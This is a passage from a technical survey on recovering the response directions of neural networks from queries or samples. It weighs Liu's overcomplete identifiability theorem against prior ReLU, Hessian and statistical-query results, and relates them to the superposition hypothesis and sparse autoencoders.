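The midpoints in Algorithm 1 have a variance of ℓ²/2 in each of d coordinates, so they typically lie about ℓ√(d/2) from the origin. The shifts barely change this distance. If R = L = 1 and Δ = 0.1, the condition ℓ ≥ 20(R + L)/Δ requires ℓ to be at least 400. With d = 4096, a plausible size for an activation in a language model, a typical query then lies about 18,000R from the origin, although the user only wants to know f within a distance R. This calculation doesn't show whether a real model could be queried that far out.

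The projection of such a point on any one response direction is much smaller, typically about ℓ/√2, or 280. The remaining factor of √d, here 64, arises because a random vector in high dimensions has only a small component along any particular direction.

The precision requirement is more severe. In the proof that the search finds every direction (Lemma 6.9), Liu needs the mass at some point on each line to exceed the level that output errors could produce. The relevant inequality can hold only if

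ε < Δ²/(10⁶ℓ¹⁰).

With Δ = 0.1 and ℓ = 400, the right-hand side is about 10⁻³⁴. For outputs near 1, double-precision arithmetic has rounding errors of roughly 10⁻¹⁶, which is 18 orders of magnitude too large. Because of the tenth power, improving the accuracy also requires much smaller errors in the outputs. Reducing Δ to 0.01 raises the minimum ℓ to 4,000 and lowers the permitted error to about 10⁻⁴⁶.

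The requirement is even stricter for ReLUs, because subtracting two nearby outputs to estimate a slope magnifies their errors. In Liu's proof, outputs accurate to ε give slopes accurate to ε^0.4, so slopes accurate to 10⁻³⁴ would require outputs accurate to 10⁻⁸⁵.

Even with perfect outputs, the algorithm would be impractical because it would still have to detect the same small masses by random sampling. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the accuracy. At ε = 10⁻³⁴ and a 10% chance of failure, the error bound for Algorithm 1 requires about 10⁷⁰ pairs of queries to estimate the mass near one slice once.

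Liu does not give these figures and reports no experiment. They come from substituting numbers into the inequalities of the proof, and they are optimistic even as a reading of it, because ℓ = 400 satisfies only one of several conditions. For example, the search leaves out a disc around the origin of the first two coordinates, and Liu has to ensure that part of every tube casts its shadow outside this disc. With the exponents in the proof, this requires

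ℓ^0.08 > 2d^1.54(20n)⁶R/(γΔ)².

For 10,000 directions with γ = 0.5, and the other values as before, the right-hand side is about 10⁴⁰. Raising this to the power 1/0.08 gives a window width of more than 10⁵⁰⁰.

These numbers are sufficient conditions, not lower bounds on the problem's difficulty. They come from an unoptimized proof meant only to show that the algorithm's requirements are polynomial, and a more careful analysis could reduce them enormously. Some other algorithm might also need far fewer queries and much less precision. But the theorem in its present form gives no reason to think that anyone could run Liu's algorithm on a network of realistic size.

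### Why the queries have to leave the ball

Some of the distance is unavoidable because, as the quadratic example showed, queries inside the ball cannot always distinguish two sets of directions. Another obstacle arises even when f has only one direction and a very simple response.

With R = 1, the single neuron f(x) = ReLU(v·x − ½) gives a nonzero output for a query x in the ball only if v·x > ½, so x has to point fairly closely towards v. For any given x, at most a fraction exp(−d/8) of all possible directions v meet this condition. With d = 4096, this bound is about 10⁻²²².

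An output of zero rules out only the values of v in this small set. N such outputs rule out at most a fraction N·exp(−d/8) of the sphere, so if N is smaller than exp(d/8), there is always some v for which every query returns zero. Basing each query on earlier outputs doesn't help, because as long as these are all zero, the algorithm makes the same queries as it would for a function that is zero everywhere. For such a v, the algorithm must return the same answer for f and −f. These differ by 1 at x = v, so the answer is wrong by at least ½ for one of them.

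Doerr and Mayer (2019), in *The recovery of ridge functions on the hypercube*, proved a result of this kind for the cube in which every coordinate lies between −1 and 1. They rescale the vector v so that the absolute values of its entries add to 1, which again keeps v·x between −1 and 1. If each entry is 1/d or −1/d at random, then v·x is a sum of d small independent terms that tend to cancel. A standard inequality for such sums shows that, for any point x in the cube, v·x reaches ½ with probability at most exp(−d/8). An algorithm that makes fewer than about exp(d/8) queries therefore has a worst-case error above a fixed constant. Doerr and Mayer proved this for randomized algorithms too, which matters here because Liu's algorithm is randomized.

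Mayer, Ullrich and Vybíral (2013) proved the corresponding result for the unit ball earlier, in *Entropy and sampling numbers of classes of ridge functions*: a deterministic algorithm can make up to 2ᵈ⁻¹ queries and still have a constant worst-case error, even if the response function has any fixed, finite number of bounded derivatives. Knowing that f varies in only one direction is almost no help if the algorithm can't find a place where f varies. They conclude that recovering a ridge function in the ball is nearly as hard as recovering an arbitrary function of d variables with the same smoothness.

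The difficulty comes from the flat region around the origin. Mayer and colleagues show that d + 1 queries near the origin are enough to find the direction if the response is smooth enough and its slope at the origin is not close to zero. A small step along axis i changes the output by an amount roughly proportional to the i-th entry of v, so the algorithm can estimate the entries one by one. The same idea works for a ReLU with a threshold of zero, using one step forwards and one backwards along each axis, but the problem becomes exponentially hard when the threshold is ½.

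Knowing more about v can also remove the difficulty. Doerr and Mayer describe an earlier algorithm by Cohen and colleagues for functions on a cube, which assumes that no entry of v is negative. The algorithm queries points along the diagonal from the origin to the corner (1, …, 1), where v·x passes through all the relevant values. It finds a place where the output changes and then works out the direction there. If the signs are unknown, the right corner could be any of the 2ᵈ.

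Mayer and colleagues found that this algorithm fails if its queries are restricted to the part of the cube inside the unit ball. The full cube contains more of the function to recover, but recovery is easier because the algorithm can query the corners. Liu's algorithm benefits similarly from distant queries.

Analytic responses are the one important exception to these lower bounds. A function is *analytic* if it equals a convergent power series around every point, and its values on any short interval then determine it everywhere. The cosine is analytic, but the ReLU is not. *Recovery of regular ridge functions on the ball* (Zaitseva, Malykhin and Ryutin, 2021) gives an algorithm that recovers a single ridge function with an analytic response from about d·log²d queries inside the ball. The algorithm queries points along random lines through the origin, where v·x is small, fits a polynomial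 to the outputs, and uses the polynomial to predict the response at larger values of v·x.

However, extrapolation magnifies errors, so output errors must be below exp(−c·log²d) for some constant c. This limit shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/d, a practical drawback that Zaitseva and colleagues acknowledge. Their algorithm avoids distant queries but requires very precise outputs. It also handles only one direction, and the earlier example of ten cosines showed how much precision several directions can require.

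The single-neuron argument also shows roughly how far out the queries need to go. A query at a distance of up to r radii gets a nonzero output for at most a fraction exp(−d/(8r²)) of directions. With d = 4096 and a billion queries, some directions will always go undetected unless r is at least about 5. Random queries have to go further, but not much further. At 32 radii, the projection of a random point on v typically has size ½, and about one query in six gets a nonzero output.

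So detecting this neuron takes queries at tens of radii, while the most favorable reading of Liu's proof puts them at 18,000 radii. The √d in Liu's query distance comes from the geometry of high-dimensional space. The rest comes from the width of the window, which the proof makes very large to separate many tubes and detect weak responses. It is not known how much narrower a better algorithm could make the window.

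## Other recovery guarantees and the conditions they need

Several groups developed methods for recovering more directions than dimensions before Liu did, and some of their algorithms finish in minutes. These methods make stronger assumptions than Liu's about the responses, the directions or the accuracy of the outputs. Most are for networks with one hidden layer, where all the responses come from the same activation function, such as the ReLU or the hyperbolic tangent (tanh).

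### Finding the creases in a ReLU network

To find the direction of a neuron ReLU(w·x + b), an algorithm can estimate the gradient of the output on each side of the neuron's crease, where w·x + b = 0, and subtract one from the other. Every other neuron contributes the same amount to both gradients, so the difference is a multiple of w. Each gradient takes d + 1 queries, so when d = 4096, finding a direction takes 8,194 queries once the algorithm has found a point on the neuron's crease.

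The algorithms find these points by querying along a straight line. The output changes slope wherever the line crosses a crease, and a random line crosses every crease once. This works even when there are more neurons than dimensions, because the algorithms handle each crossing separately.

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, tested this approach on small networks, including some trained to classify images of handwritten digits. They recovered the first-layer weights very accurately, and the number of queries grew linearly with the number of neurons in that layer. Like Liu, they queried far from the origin, but their reason was that creases lie closer together near the origin, where the algorithm could confuse them. The method also extends to deeper layers, whose creases bend where they cross the creases of earlier layers. The amount of bending reveals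 the weight between the two neurons whose creases cross.

A binary search is a fast way to find a crease on a line. It compares the slopes at the ends and the middle, then continues in a half where the slope changes. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks From Queries*, give a simple network that defeats this search:

ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − h) − ReLU(2x − 2a − h).

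The output is zero except between a and a + h, where it rises to h/2 and falls back to zero. Unless the search queries a point in this interval, every slope it measures is zero, so it can't tell which half contains the bump. Finding the bump takes roughly 1/h queries.

Their own algorithm checks the slope at regular intervals instead. It can miss very narrow bumps, but they prove that these arise only from groups of very similar neurons. They also prove that at most two neurons or a linear function can replace each group. This was the first polynomial-time algorithm for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks that makes no assumption about how the directions are arranged. It guarantees a small average squared error over Gaussian inputs, but it may not recover every direction. Chen, Klivans and Meka note that without separation, no algorithm could recover them all from a bounded number of queries.

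*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) keeps the binary search and excludes the networks on which it fails. One of its conditions is that no two segments of the output along an axis lie on the same straight line. The bump violates this because the output is zero on both sides. The excluded networks have *measure zero*, meaning that weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of producing one. For every other network with one hidden layer, the algorithm reconstructs the function exactly. The number of queries is proportional to n(d + log(1/η)), where η measures how far the network is from violating the conditions. With n = 10,000 neurons and d = 4096, the nd term is about 41 million.

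Daniely and Granot's theorem excludes only a set of networks of measure zero, but it relies on exact outputs. They show that adding a random number between −2⁻ᵈ and 2⁻ᵈ to each weight almost always produces an allowed network. In 1,000 dimensions, these changes are at most about 10⁻³⁰¹. The theorem therefore covers a 1,000-dimensional version of the bump with weights changed this much, but the algorithm would have to detect a similarly tiny difference between the slopes on either side. Daniely and Granot acknowledge that real outputs have a limited number of digits, which could prevent the reconstruction when η is very small.

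Typical networks require less precision. Suppose 10,000 creases cross a line of length 1 at random points. The closest two are typically about 10⁻⁸ apart, so steps of 10⁻¹⁰ should usually be short enough not to cross a second crease. Rounding errors of 10⁻¹⁶ in the outputs would then change the measured slopes by only a few millionths, but an output error of 0.001 could change them by 20 million. Rolnick and Körding warn that anyone who wants to hide a network's weights can defeat their method by adding noise to its outputs.

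Daniely and Granot also reconstruct many ReLU networks with two hidden layers, which they call three-layer networks. Their algorithm identifies a first-layer crease by checking that it continues straight across the whole input space. After recovering the first layer, the algorithm can compute an input that produces any desired set of non-negative first-layer outputs, and so query the second layer directly. This step requires the first layer's directions to be linearly independent, so the layer cannot be overcomplete.

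### Using the curvature of a smooth network

A network with a smooth activation such as tanh has no creases, but its curvature also reveals the directions. The second derivatives of f at a point form a d × d matrix called the *Hessian*. For a sum of ridge functions with smooth responses, it is

H(x) = s₁″(v₁·x) v₁v₁ᵀ + … + sₙ″(vₙ·x) vₙvₙᵀ.

The entries of the matrix vvᵀ are products of pairs of entries of v, and the matrix determines v up to sign. Every Hessian is a linear combination of the same n matrices of this form, one for each direction, because moving x changes only the coefficients. Gradients are similarly combinations of the n directions, but overcomplete directions usually span the whole space, in which case the span of the gradients does not help identify them. Symmetric d × d matrices form a space of d(d + 1)/2 dimensions, so the n matrices can span a small part of it even when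 n is much larger than d.

Fornasier, Klock and colleagues use this to find the directions in *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases* (2022). They estimate Hessians at random points from differences between outputs at nearby inputs, and find the n-dimensional space that the Hessians span. They then look for unit vectors u such that uuᵀ lies in this space. The score of u is the squared length of the projection of uuᵀ onto the space, which is 1 for a true direction. The algorithm starts from a random u, adjusts it to increase the score until the score stops improving, and repeats this until it has found n directions.

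In experiments on tanh networks with up to 50 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the algorithm recovered all the directions. In the largest case, it used about 3,900 Hessians and found the directions in less than two minutes. Fornasier and colleagues also tried training a second network to imitate the first, but could not find settings that worked at this size, even with 50 minutes of training. So recovering twenty directions per dimension can be practical under favorable conditions. It would be harder at the scale of a language model, since a Hessian with d = 4096 has almost 17 million entries, and 10,000 such Hessians would fill about 1.3 terabytes in double precision.

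The favorable conditions are fairly restrictive. The activation function must have three bounded derivatives, and the user must know both it and the number of neurons. The queries must be free of noise. The biases must lie in a limited range, roughly −0.6 to 0.6 for tanh, and the directions must be drawn at random from the unit sphere. Fornasier and colleagues also assume without proof that the Hessians vary enough to span all n matrices. Even then, they prove a polynomial running time only when n is at most proportional to d. With more neurons, the search might keep stopping at false maxima, though this does not seem to have been a serious problem in the experiments.

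The method doesn't work for ReLUs. *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights* (Fiedler, Fornasier and colleagues, 2021) points out that the Hessian of a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere.

### What "generic" excludes

A property holds for *generic* sets of n directions if the sets without it have measure zero. Linear independence of every d directions is one such property. The Hessian method instead requires that the matrices vᵢvᵢᵀ be linearly independent and that their span not contain uuᵀ for any other unit vector u. This can hold for generic directions only up to n = d(d − 1)/2, which is 1,225 when d = 50.

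Consider three neurons in three dimensions. If their directions are linearly independent, a combination of the matrices vᵢvᵢᵀ has rank one only when a single coefficient is nonzero, so the search finds the three true directions and nothing else. Now suppose that the directions lie in one plane:

v₁ = (1, 0, 0), v₂ = (0, 1, 0), v₃ = (1, 1, 0)/√2.

Take the false direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Multiplying out the entries shows that

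uuᵀ = −0.12 v₁v₁ᵀ + 0.16 v₂v₂ᵀ + 0.96 v₃v₃ᵀ,

so u gets a perfect score. So does every other unit vector in the plane, because the three matrices span all the symmetric matrices on that plane. The algorithm would return arbitrary directions from it.

The outputs still determine the three directions if the neurons use tanh, because tanh satisfies the Lipschitz condition in the uniqueness proof. Liu's theorem covers this case with γ = 0.71. The Hessian method fails because it keeps only the span of the Hessians and discards how the coefficients vary from point to point.

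Sets close to this one also make recovery harder, and they do not have measure zero. If v₃ tilts out of the plane by 0.01 radians, the directions are linearly independent, but u still scores at least 0.9998, so small errors in the Hessians could hide the difference. This is why the guarantee of Fornasier and colleagues relies on *incoherence*, a stronger condition than genericity. The inner product of any two directions must be at most a constant times √(log n/d) in absolute value, and every group of about d/log n directions must be nearly perpendicular to one another. Random directions in high dimensions almost always satisfy this.

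Fiedler and colleagues extend the Hessian method to deeper smooth networks. The gradient of a second-layer neuron is a combination of first-layer directions, with coefficients that depend on the slopes of the first-layer neurons at the input. The neuron's direction in input space therefore changes with the input. Fiedler and colleagues sample Hessians close to one chosen input, where these directions are almost constant, and recover *entangled weights*, which combine the weights of successive layers with the slopes at that input.

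An older approach to smooth networks allows complex inputs. Since tanh is infinite at iπ/2, a neuron tanh(v·x + b) becomes infinite on a set of complex inputs whose orientation reveals v, much as the orientation of a ReLU neuron's crease would. In 1994 Charles Fefferman used these infinities to prove that the outputs of suitable deep tanh networks determine their weights, up to symmetries such as reordering the neurons. As Fiedler and colleagues explain, the proof assumes exact knowledge of the output at every input. It doesn't show how to find the weights from finitely many queries.

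### Why random samples are harder

Both the crease and Hessian methods compare outputs at nearby points, but random samples in high dimensions are too far apart for this. Two points drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution in 4,096 dimensions are typically about 90 units apart. A learner that can't choose its inputs has to detect the directions by averaging over many samples.

When inputs are Gaussian, we can write a response function as a sum of *Hermite polynomials*, which begin with z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z and are uncorrelated with one another. The *information exponent* p is the lowest nonzero degree in the sum. If two unit vectors have inner product c, the degree-p Hermite polynomials along them have correlation cᵖ. A random guess in 4,096 dimensions typically has an inner product of about 1/64 with the true direction, so for p = 3 the correlation is about 1/262,000. The samples therefore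 give the learner very little information about which way to move its guess.

Oko, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Learning sum of diverse features*, prove that a form of gradient descent can nevertheless learn certain sums of n ridge functions from about n·dᵖ⁻¹ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 50 directions, p = 3 and d = 4096, this is over 800 million samples. The responses are unknown polynomials, and the outputs can contain random noise. But the directions must be nearly perpendicular, with n smaller than the larger of √d and the reciprocal of the largest overlap between two directions. No overcomplete set satisfies this, because any set of more than d unit vectors contains a pair that overlaps by at least 1/d. According to Liu, another sample-based method for general responses, by Sedghi and colleagues (2016), assumes linearly independent directions, so it can't handle more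 than d of them either.

Theorists study the limits of learning from samples with the *statistical query* model. The learner asks for the average of some function of the input and output, and receives an answer that can be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. Despite the word "query", it does not choose any inputs. An average over N samples is accurate to about 1/√N, so a proof that τ must be tiny suggests that the learner would need a huge number of samples. A *correlational* query can ask only for the average of the output multiplied by a function of the input. Gradient descent on the squared error learns about the target through averages of this kind.

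The lower bounds rely on hiding the true directions among a huge number of nearly perpendicular alternatives, whose degree-p Hermite polynomials are nearly uncorrelated. For any correlational query, only a few of these alternatives give an answer that differs from zero by more than the tolerance, so an adversary can answer zero nearly every time.

A single ReLU is easy to detect because its information exponent is 1, but several ReLUs can cancel one another's low-degree parts. For example, take four directions in a plane, 45 degrees apart, and let

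f(x) = |v₁·x| − |v₂·x| + |v₃·x| − |v₄·x|.

This is a network of eight ReLUs, two for each absolute value. On any circle around the origin in this plane, f rises and falls four times, so under Gaussian inputs it is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree three or less. If the plane is hidden in a space with thousands of dimensions, a learner that has only random samples must find it from correlations of degree four or higher. Sixteen ReLUs arranged in the same way would raise that minimum degree to eight, but a learner that can query f could still find the creases easily.

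*Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2020) proves a lower bound that grows like the input dimension d raised to a power proportional to the number of ReLUs, k, when their coefficients can have either sign. If all the coefficients are positive, it gives a polynomial-time algorithm, but only for k up to roughly √(log d). *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (2020) also proves bounds that grow faster than any polynomial in the number of neurons. *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2023) gives the first algorithm that works under Gaussian inputs for any constant number of neurons. An overcomplete network has more than d neurons, so a guarantee for a constant number is still far from covering superposition.

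The obstacle seems to be computation, at least when the coefficients are positive. Polynomially many samples then contain enough information to learn the function, according to *Small Covers for Near-Zero Sets of Polynomials and Learning Latent Variable Models* (2020). An earlier algorithm uses only that many, but its running time includes a term of (k/ε)^O(k²), where k is the number of neurons and ε is the allowed error. With k = 10, ε = 0.1 and a constant of 1 in the exponent, this term is 10²⁰⁰.

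None of this proves that learning from samples is impossible. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* that earlier lower bounds for ReLU networks applied only to correlational queries or to adversarial noise. Their bound covers general statistical queries with noise-free outputs, but only for networks with two hidden layers. Oko and colleagues prove a general bound for sums of ridge functions with noisy outputs. It holds even when the directions are nearly perpendicular, and for some polynomials the required precision is an arbitrarily high power of d. Chen, Klivans and Meka give an algorithm that learns all one-hidden-layer ReLU networks in polynomial time by querying them at inputs it chooses, including the networks used to prove the correlational bounds. Choosing the inputs therefore probably does make learning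 easier.

### The assumptions side by side

The table lists what each result assumes. For results that also cover deeper networks, "more than d" refers to the first layer.

| Result | Data | Responses | Directions | More than d? | Output errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolnick and Körding | Chosen queries | ReLU | Generic, with intersecting creases for connected neurons | Yes | None |
| Chen, Klivans and Meka | Chosen queries | ReLU | Any, but recovers only the function | Yes | None |
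| Daniely and Granot | Chosen queries | ReLU | Generic | Yes with one hidden layer, no with two | None |
| Fornasier and colleagues | Chosen queries | One known smooth activation | Random on the sphere | Yes, up to roughly d² | None |
| Oko and colleagues | Gaussian samples | Polynomials with the same p > 2 | Nearly perpendicular | No | Random noise |
| Liu | Chosen queries | Any Lipschitz functions | Separated by γ | Yes | Any error up to a tiny ε |

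Of these results, only Liu's covers a sum that mixes ReLUs, sines and tanh functions along arbitrary separated directions. Its Fourier search doesn't depend on a particular kind of crease or curvature, but this generality requires many more queries. With d = 4096, the earlier estimate for Liu's algorithm was about 10⁷⁰ pairs of queries to examine a single slice once, whereas the method of Daniely and Granot needs tens of millions of queries for a typical network with 10,000 neurons.

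The last column makes Liu's result look more robust than it would be in practice, because the proof permits only errors far smaller than ordinary rounding errors. Neither Rolnick and Körding nor Fornasier and colleagues give guarantees for noisy outputs, but their experiments succeeded on real computers despite rounding errors. No well-known follow-up yet runs Liu's algorithm or weakens its assumptions.

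## What a recovered direction is, and what superposition claims

The algorithms described so far find response directions, whereas the superposition hypothesis is about the directions along which a network stores features. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model the two are the same, because the network's second step reuses the weights of the first. In other networks they can differ, even with only two features in two dimensions.

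### Storing a feature and reading it out

Suppose a network stores two features along the directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), so that the activation is h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂. The inner product of h with w₁ is x₁ + 0.6x₂, which mixes the features. To obtain x₁ alone, a later layer has to take the inner product of h with (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to w₂. The inner product with (0, 1.25) gives x₂ alone.

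If the later layer applies a ReLU to each of these inner products and adds the results, its output is a sum of two ridge functions of h. A query algorithm would return their response directions, (0.8, −0.6) and (0, 1). Both are correct, but each is about 37 degrees from the direction along which the network stores the corresponding feature.

A sparse autoencoder has two sets of directions. Its encoder takes inner products of the activation with one set to estimate the feature values, and its decoder multiplies these values by the other set to rebuild the activation. Shi and colleagues treat the decoder's directions as the candidate feature directions, whereas Liu's theorem is about directions like the encoder's.

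The two theories also make different assumptions. *Llama Scope* (2024) defines the superposition hypothesis to include the claim that only a few features are active at a time. Liu says nothing about how many features are active, because the theorem doesn't refer to a network's data. The theorem does require the function to be a sum of one-directional responses, which is not part of the superposition hypothesis.

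### Queries to the toy model's decoder

The toy model is the most favorable case for applying Liu's theorem to superposition. Take the pentagon, with five directions w₀, …, w₄ of length one in a plane, each 72 degrees from the next. Neighboring directions have an inner product of 0.309, so set every bias to −0.309, which exactly cancels the interference from one fully active neighbor. The decoder's estimate of feature i is then

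ReLU(wᵢ·h − 0.309).

This is a ridge function of the activation h. If someone can choose h and read off the sum of the five estimates, they are querying a sum of five ridge functions in two dimensions. The responses are zero at the origin, their slopes never exceed 1, and γ is 0.59, so all of Liu's assumptions hold. The five directions are identifiable, and they are also the directions along which the network stores the five features. (Queries at the network's five-number input would give different directions.)

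But now suppose that features 0 and 2 are both active with value 1. Their directions are 144 degrees apart, and w₁ lies halfway between them, so

h = w₀ + w₂ = 0.618·w₁.

The decoder's estimate of feature 1 is 0.618 − 0.309 = 0.309. Features 0 and 2 each have an inner product of only 0.191 with h, so their estimates are zero. The estimates for features 3 and 4 are also zero. The output is therefore nonzero only for feature 1, even though feature 1 is absent and features 0 and 2 are fully active.

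If features 0 and 1 are active instead, each has an inner product of 1.309, and the decoder returns exactly 1 for both and 0 for the rest. Of the ten pairs of fully active features, the decoder recovers the five neighboring pairs correctly, but for each of the other five it returns only the single feature in between.

Features stored in opposite directions raise another problem. At 80% sparsity, Elhage and colleagues' network stores four features as two opposite pairs. With zero biases, the two estimates from each pair merge into the single response |z|, so Liu's algorithm would return two directions for the four features. A researcher could see that the recovered response rises on both sides of zero, but could not tell from the function whether it comes from two features or from one whose size matters but whose sign does not.

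### Which features are active

Better knowledge of the directions would not correct the mistake about features 0 and 2, because the activation 0.618·w₁ also arises when feature 1 is active alone with value 0.618. No decoder can tell the two cases apart. Mixtures of the two also give the same activation, so infinitely many combinations of feature values fit it.

Choosing among them requires an assumption about the features, and different assumptions can give different answers for the same activation and directions. One assumption is that as few features as possible are active, which here means feature 1 alone. If each feature is active 5% of the time, inputs with only feature 1 active are 19 times as common as inputs with only features 0 and 2 active, so this assumption is usually right. Another is that every feature is either 0 or 1. Feature 1 alone would then give w₁ rather than 0.618·w₁,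 so features 0 and 2 must both be active.

Strong enough sparsity removes the ambiguity completely. Suppose any d of the directions are linearly independent and no input has more than d/2 active features. If two different combinations of features gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a linear relation among at most d directions, which would contradict their independence. In the pentagon, d = 2, so the guarantee covers only inputs with at most one active feature.

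Larger spaces can hold many more features, but how many depends on the decoder. According to Shi and colleagues, a decoder that solves an optimization problem for each activation can recover every combination of k active features out of n if the dimension d is roughly k·log(n/k), provided the directions are suitable. A single linear map needs roughly k² dimensions. With a million features, of which 100 are active, the optimizing decoder needs about 900 dimensions and the linear map about 10,000, leaving out constants and the linear map's logarithmic factors. An activation with a few thousand dimensions could therefore contain enough information to determine the active features, even if no linear readout could recover them all.

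### The directions of a network with one hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer, the response directions are the neurons' input weights, scaled to length one. Anyone who has the weights can list these directions without querying the network.

The query algorithm is useful to someone who can use a model but can't see its weights. Liu mentions copying a model through its public interface as one application. Interpretability researchers usually have the weights already, but many neurons are polysemantic, which makes them hard to interpret even when their response directions are known exactly.

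"More directions than dimensions" can mean two things. A layer of 4,000 neurons that takes in a 1,000-dimensional vector has up to 4,000 response directions in 1,000 dimensions, so the directions are overcomplete in Liu's sense. This is true of any such layer with random weights. Superposition among the neurons would mean that the layer's 4,000 outputs represent more than 4,000 features.

The uniqueness proof limits what this second claim can mean. It shows that the exact function computed by a layer of 4,000 ReLU neurons cannot also be a sum of 5,000 features that each respond nonlinearly along their own direction, with a bounded slope. If the layer computes more features than it has neurons, then the computation is only approximate, or it is right only on some inputs, or the features are not ridge functions.

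An example with a single neuron shows how the claim can be true on typical inputs. Suppose a task requires ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), which is nonlinear along each coordinate axis. The single neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂) gives the same output whenever at most one input is nonzero or both have the same sign. But at (1, −1) the correct output is 1, and the neuron outputs 0. If the data never contain inputs with opposite signs, one neuron can replace the two without changing the output on any of the data. A query algorithm applied to that neuron would find one direction, (1, 1)/√2.

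Shi and colleagues describe a series of experiments that looked for this kind of sharing in trained networks. A network with 50 ReLU neurons has to output ReLU(xᵢ) separately for each of 100 sparse inputs. The first experiment seemed to succeed, since the error was lower than that of a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest. Later work found that the task had accidentally included a linear mixture of the inputs, and that removing this mixture eliminated the advantage. When trained on the corrected task with squared error, the network handled half the inputs and ignored the rest.

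The network did learn to share neurons when the loss used the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily. Each input then used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. The outputs were only approximate, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1.

Liu's algorithm would return at most 50 directions for this network, each mixing about a dozen inputs. The query space has 100 dimensions, so these directions would not be overcomplete, even though the network handles twice as many features as it has neurons. Recovering the 100 features would require further analysis of how the neurons work together.

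### Features that have no response direction of their own

Suppose x₁ is 1 if a text is in French and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if the text is about cooking. The neuron

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

computes the AND of the two features: it outputs 1 for French texts about cooking and 0 for everything else. Its one response direction is (1, 1)/√2, which is neither the direction of "French" nor that of "cooking". Someone who recovered this direction would know that the output depends on the sum of the two coordinates. To learn that the sum comes from two separate properties, they would need to know something about the inputs.

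The response direction of an AND isn't even fixed by what the network does on its data. The function

x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

is also 1 when both features are present and 0 for the other three combinations. It is equal to the smaller of x₁ and x₂, and its only nonlinear direction is (1, −1)/√2, perpendicular to that of the first neuron. Queries can easily tell the two functions apart, because at (½, ½) the first is 0 and the second is ½. But no input in the data has half the property of being in French. The recovered direction therefore shows how a particular network implements the AND, and two networks that behave identically on all their data can have completely different response directions.

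A network with many inputs can compute many ANDs using shared neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues in which each ReLU neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and subtracts 1, so it is positive only if at least two of its inputs are active. To check whether inputs i and j are both active, we average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. If i and j are the only active inputs, each of these neurons outputs 1, so the average is 1.

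Other active inputs cause errors. Suppose each neuron is connected to any given input with probability 0.1. If i and one other input are active but j is not, about a tenth of these neurons are also connected to the other input, so they output 1 and the average is 0.1 instead of 0. If ten inputs other than i and j are active, and i and j are not, the average is about 0.35, so the construction works only if few inputs are active at once.

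A thousand inputs form 499,500 pairs, so giving each pair its own neuron, ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1), would produce 499,500 response directions. In the shared construction, each neuron combines a random set of inputs, and its response direction doesn't belong to any particular pair. This construction saves neurons only when the number of inputs, n, is enormous. The number of neurons it needs grows like the eighth power of log n, which Shi and colleagues calculate as about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs, before any constants, compared with about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs.

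Hänni and colleagues also show that a suitable random network with one hidden layer allows approximate readouts of all the pairwise ANDs. Being able to read a feature out of a layer is therefore weak evidence that training put it there or that later layers use it.

Some features may need more than one direction each. Shi and colleagues report that days of the week and months of the year can form circles in two-dimensional subspaces of a language model's activations, although researchers disagree about whether these are single features. Suppose a later layer responds to the distance of h from the center of such a circle. This function has no preferred direction in the plane. The sum of |v·h| over ten evenly spaced lines, suitably scaled, matches it to within 0.7% everywhere. Rotating all ten lines by 9 degrees gives an equally good match. An analysis restricted to ridge functions could therefore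 describe one two-dimensional feature as ten arbitrary directions.

### The case for optimism

Liu's main point about identifiability still holds. If the responses are nonlinear with bounded slope, the function's values throughout the space are enough to determine a million directions in a thousand dimensions. This corrects the common and plausible belief that overcomplete features are inherently ambiguous. That belief comes from considering a single activation, which has infinitely many decompositions into the directions when they outnumber the dimensions. Liu reads Elhage and colleagues as making this argument, and notes that it would be correct if the responses were linear.

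The theorem also doesn't require sparsity. It would still apply if ten thousand properties were active on every input, or if two properties always occurred together, because it depends only on how the function responds to queries. Even when the directions overlap heavily, the number of queries grows only polynomially.

Another advantage is that a response direction affects the output by definition. As *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains, tests of sparse autoencoders typically count a known feature as recovered if some learned direction is close enough to it, often ignoring the sign, and rarely check whether each recovered feature has a causal effect. When the sign is ignored, a learned direction exactly opposite to the true one can count as a match, even though an encoder with a ReLU would output zero whenever the feature was active. The paper identifies opposite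 pairs of directions, combined with encoders that pass only positive values, as one source of features that have no effect.

So a large number of directions does not by itself prevent a researcher from learning how the rest of a network responds to an activation. This is a reason for optimism about superposition, but it applies to activation features only if the later computation is close to a sum of ridge functions, each feature has its own nonlinear response, and the network stores each feature along the same direction it responds to. The toy model meets all three conditions by construction.

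### Learning feature directions from activations

Sparse autoencoders learn directions from recorded activations rather than from queries. Theorists have proved some guarantees for this approach too, and these directly concern the directions in the superposition hypothesis.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen et al., 2025) models each recorded activation as an exact weighted sum of feature directions. For example, the activation in the middle of a crime story might combine "muddy footprint" and "broken window". The weights cannot be negative, so a direction can't be confused with its opposite. There can be more features than dimensions, and the number of features doesn't have to be known, whereas earlier proofs in this area generally assumed it was.

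Four conditions make the directions identifiable:

- Each activation contains at most s features, where s stays fixed as the number of features n grows.
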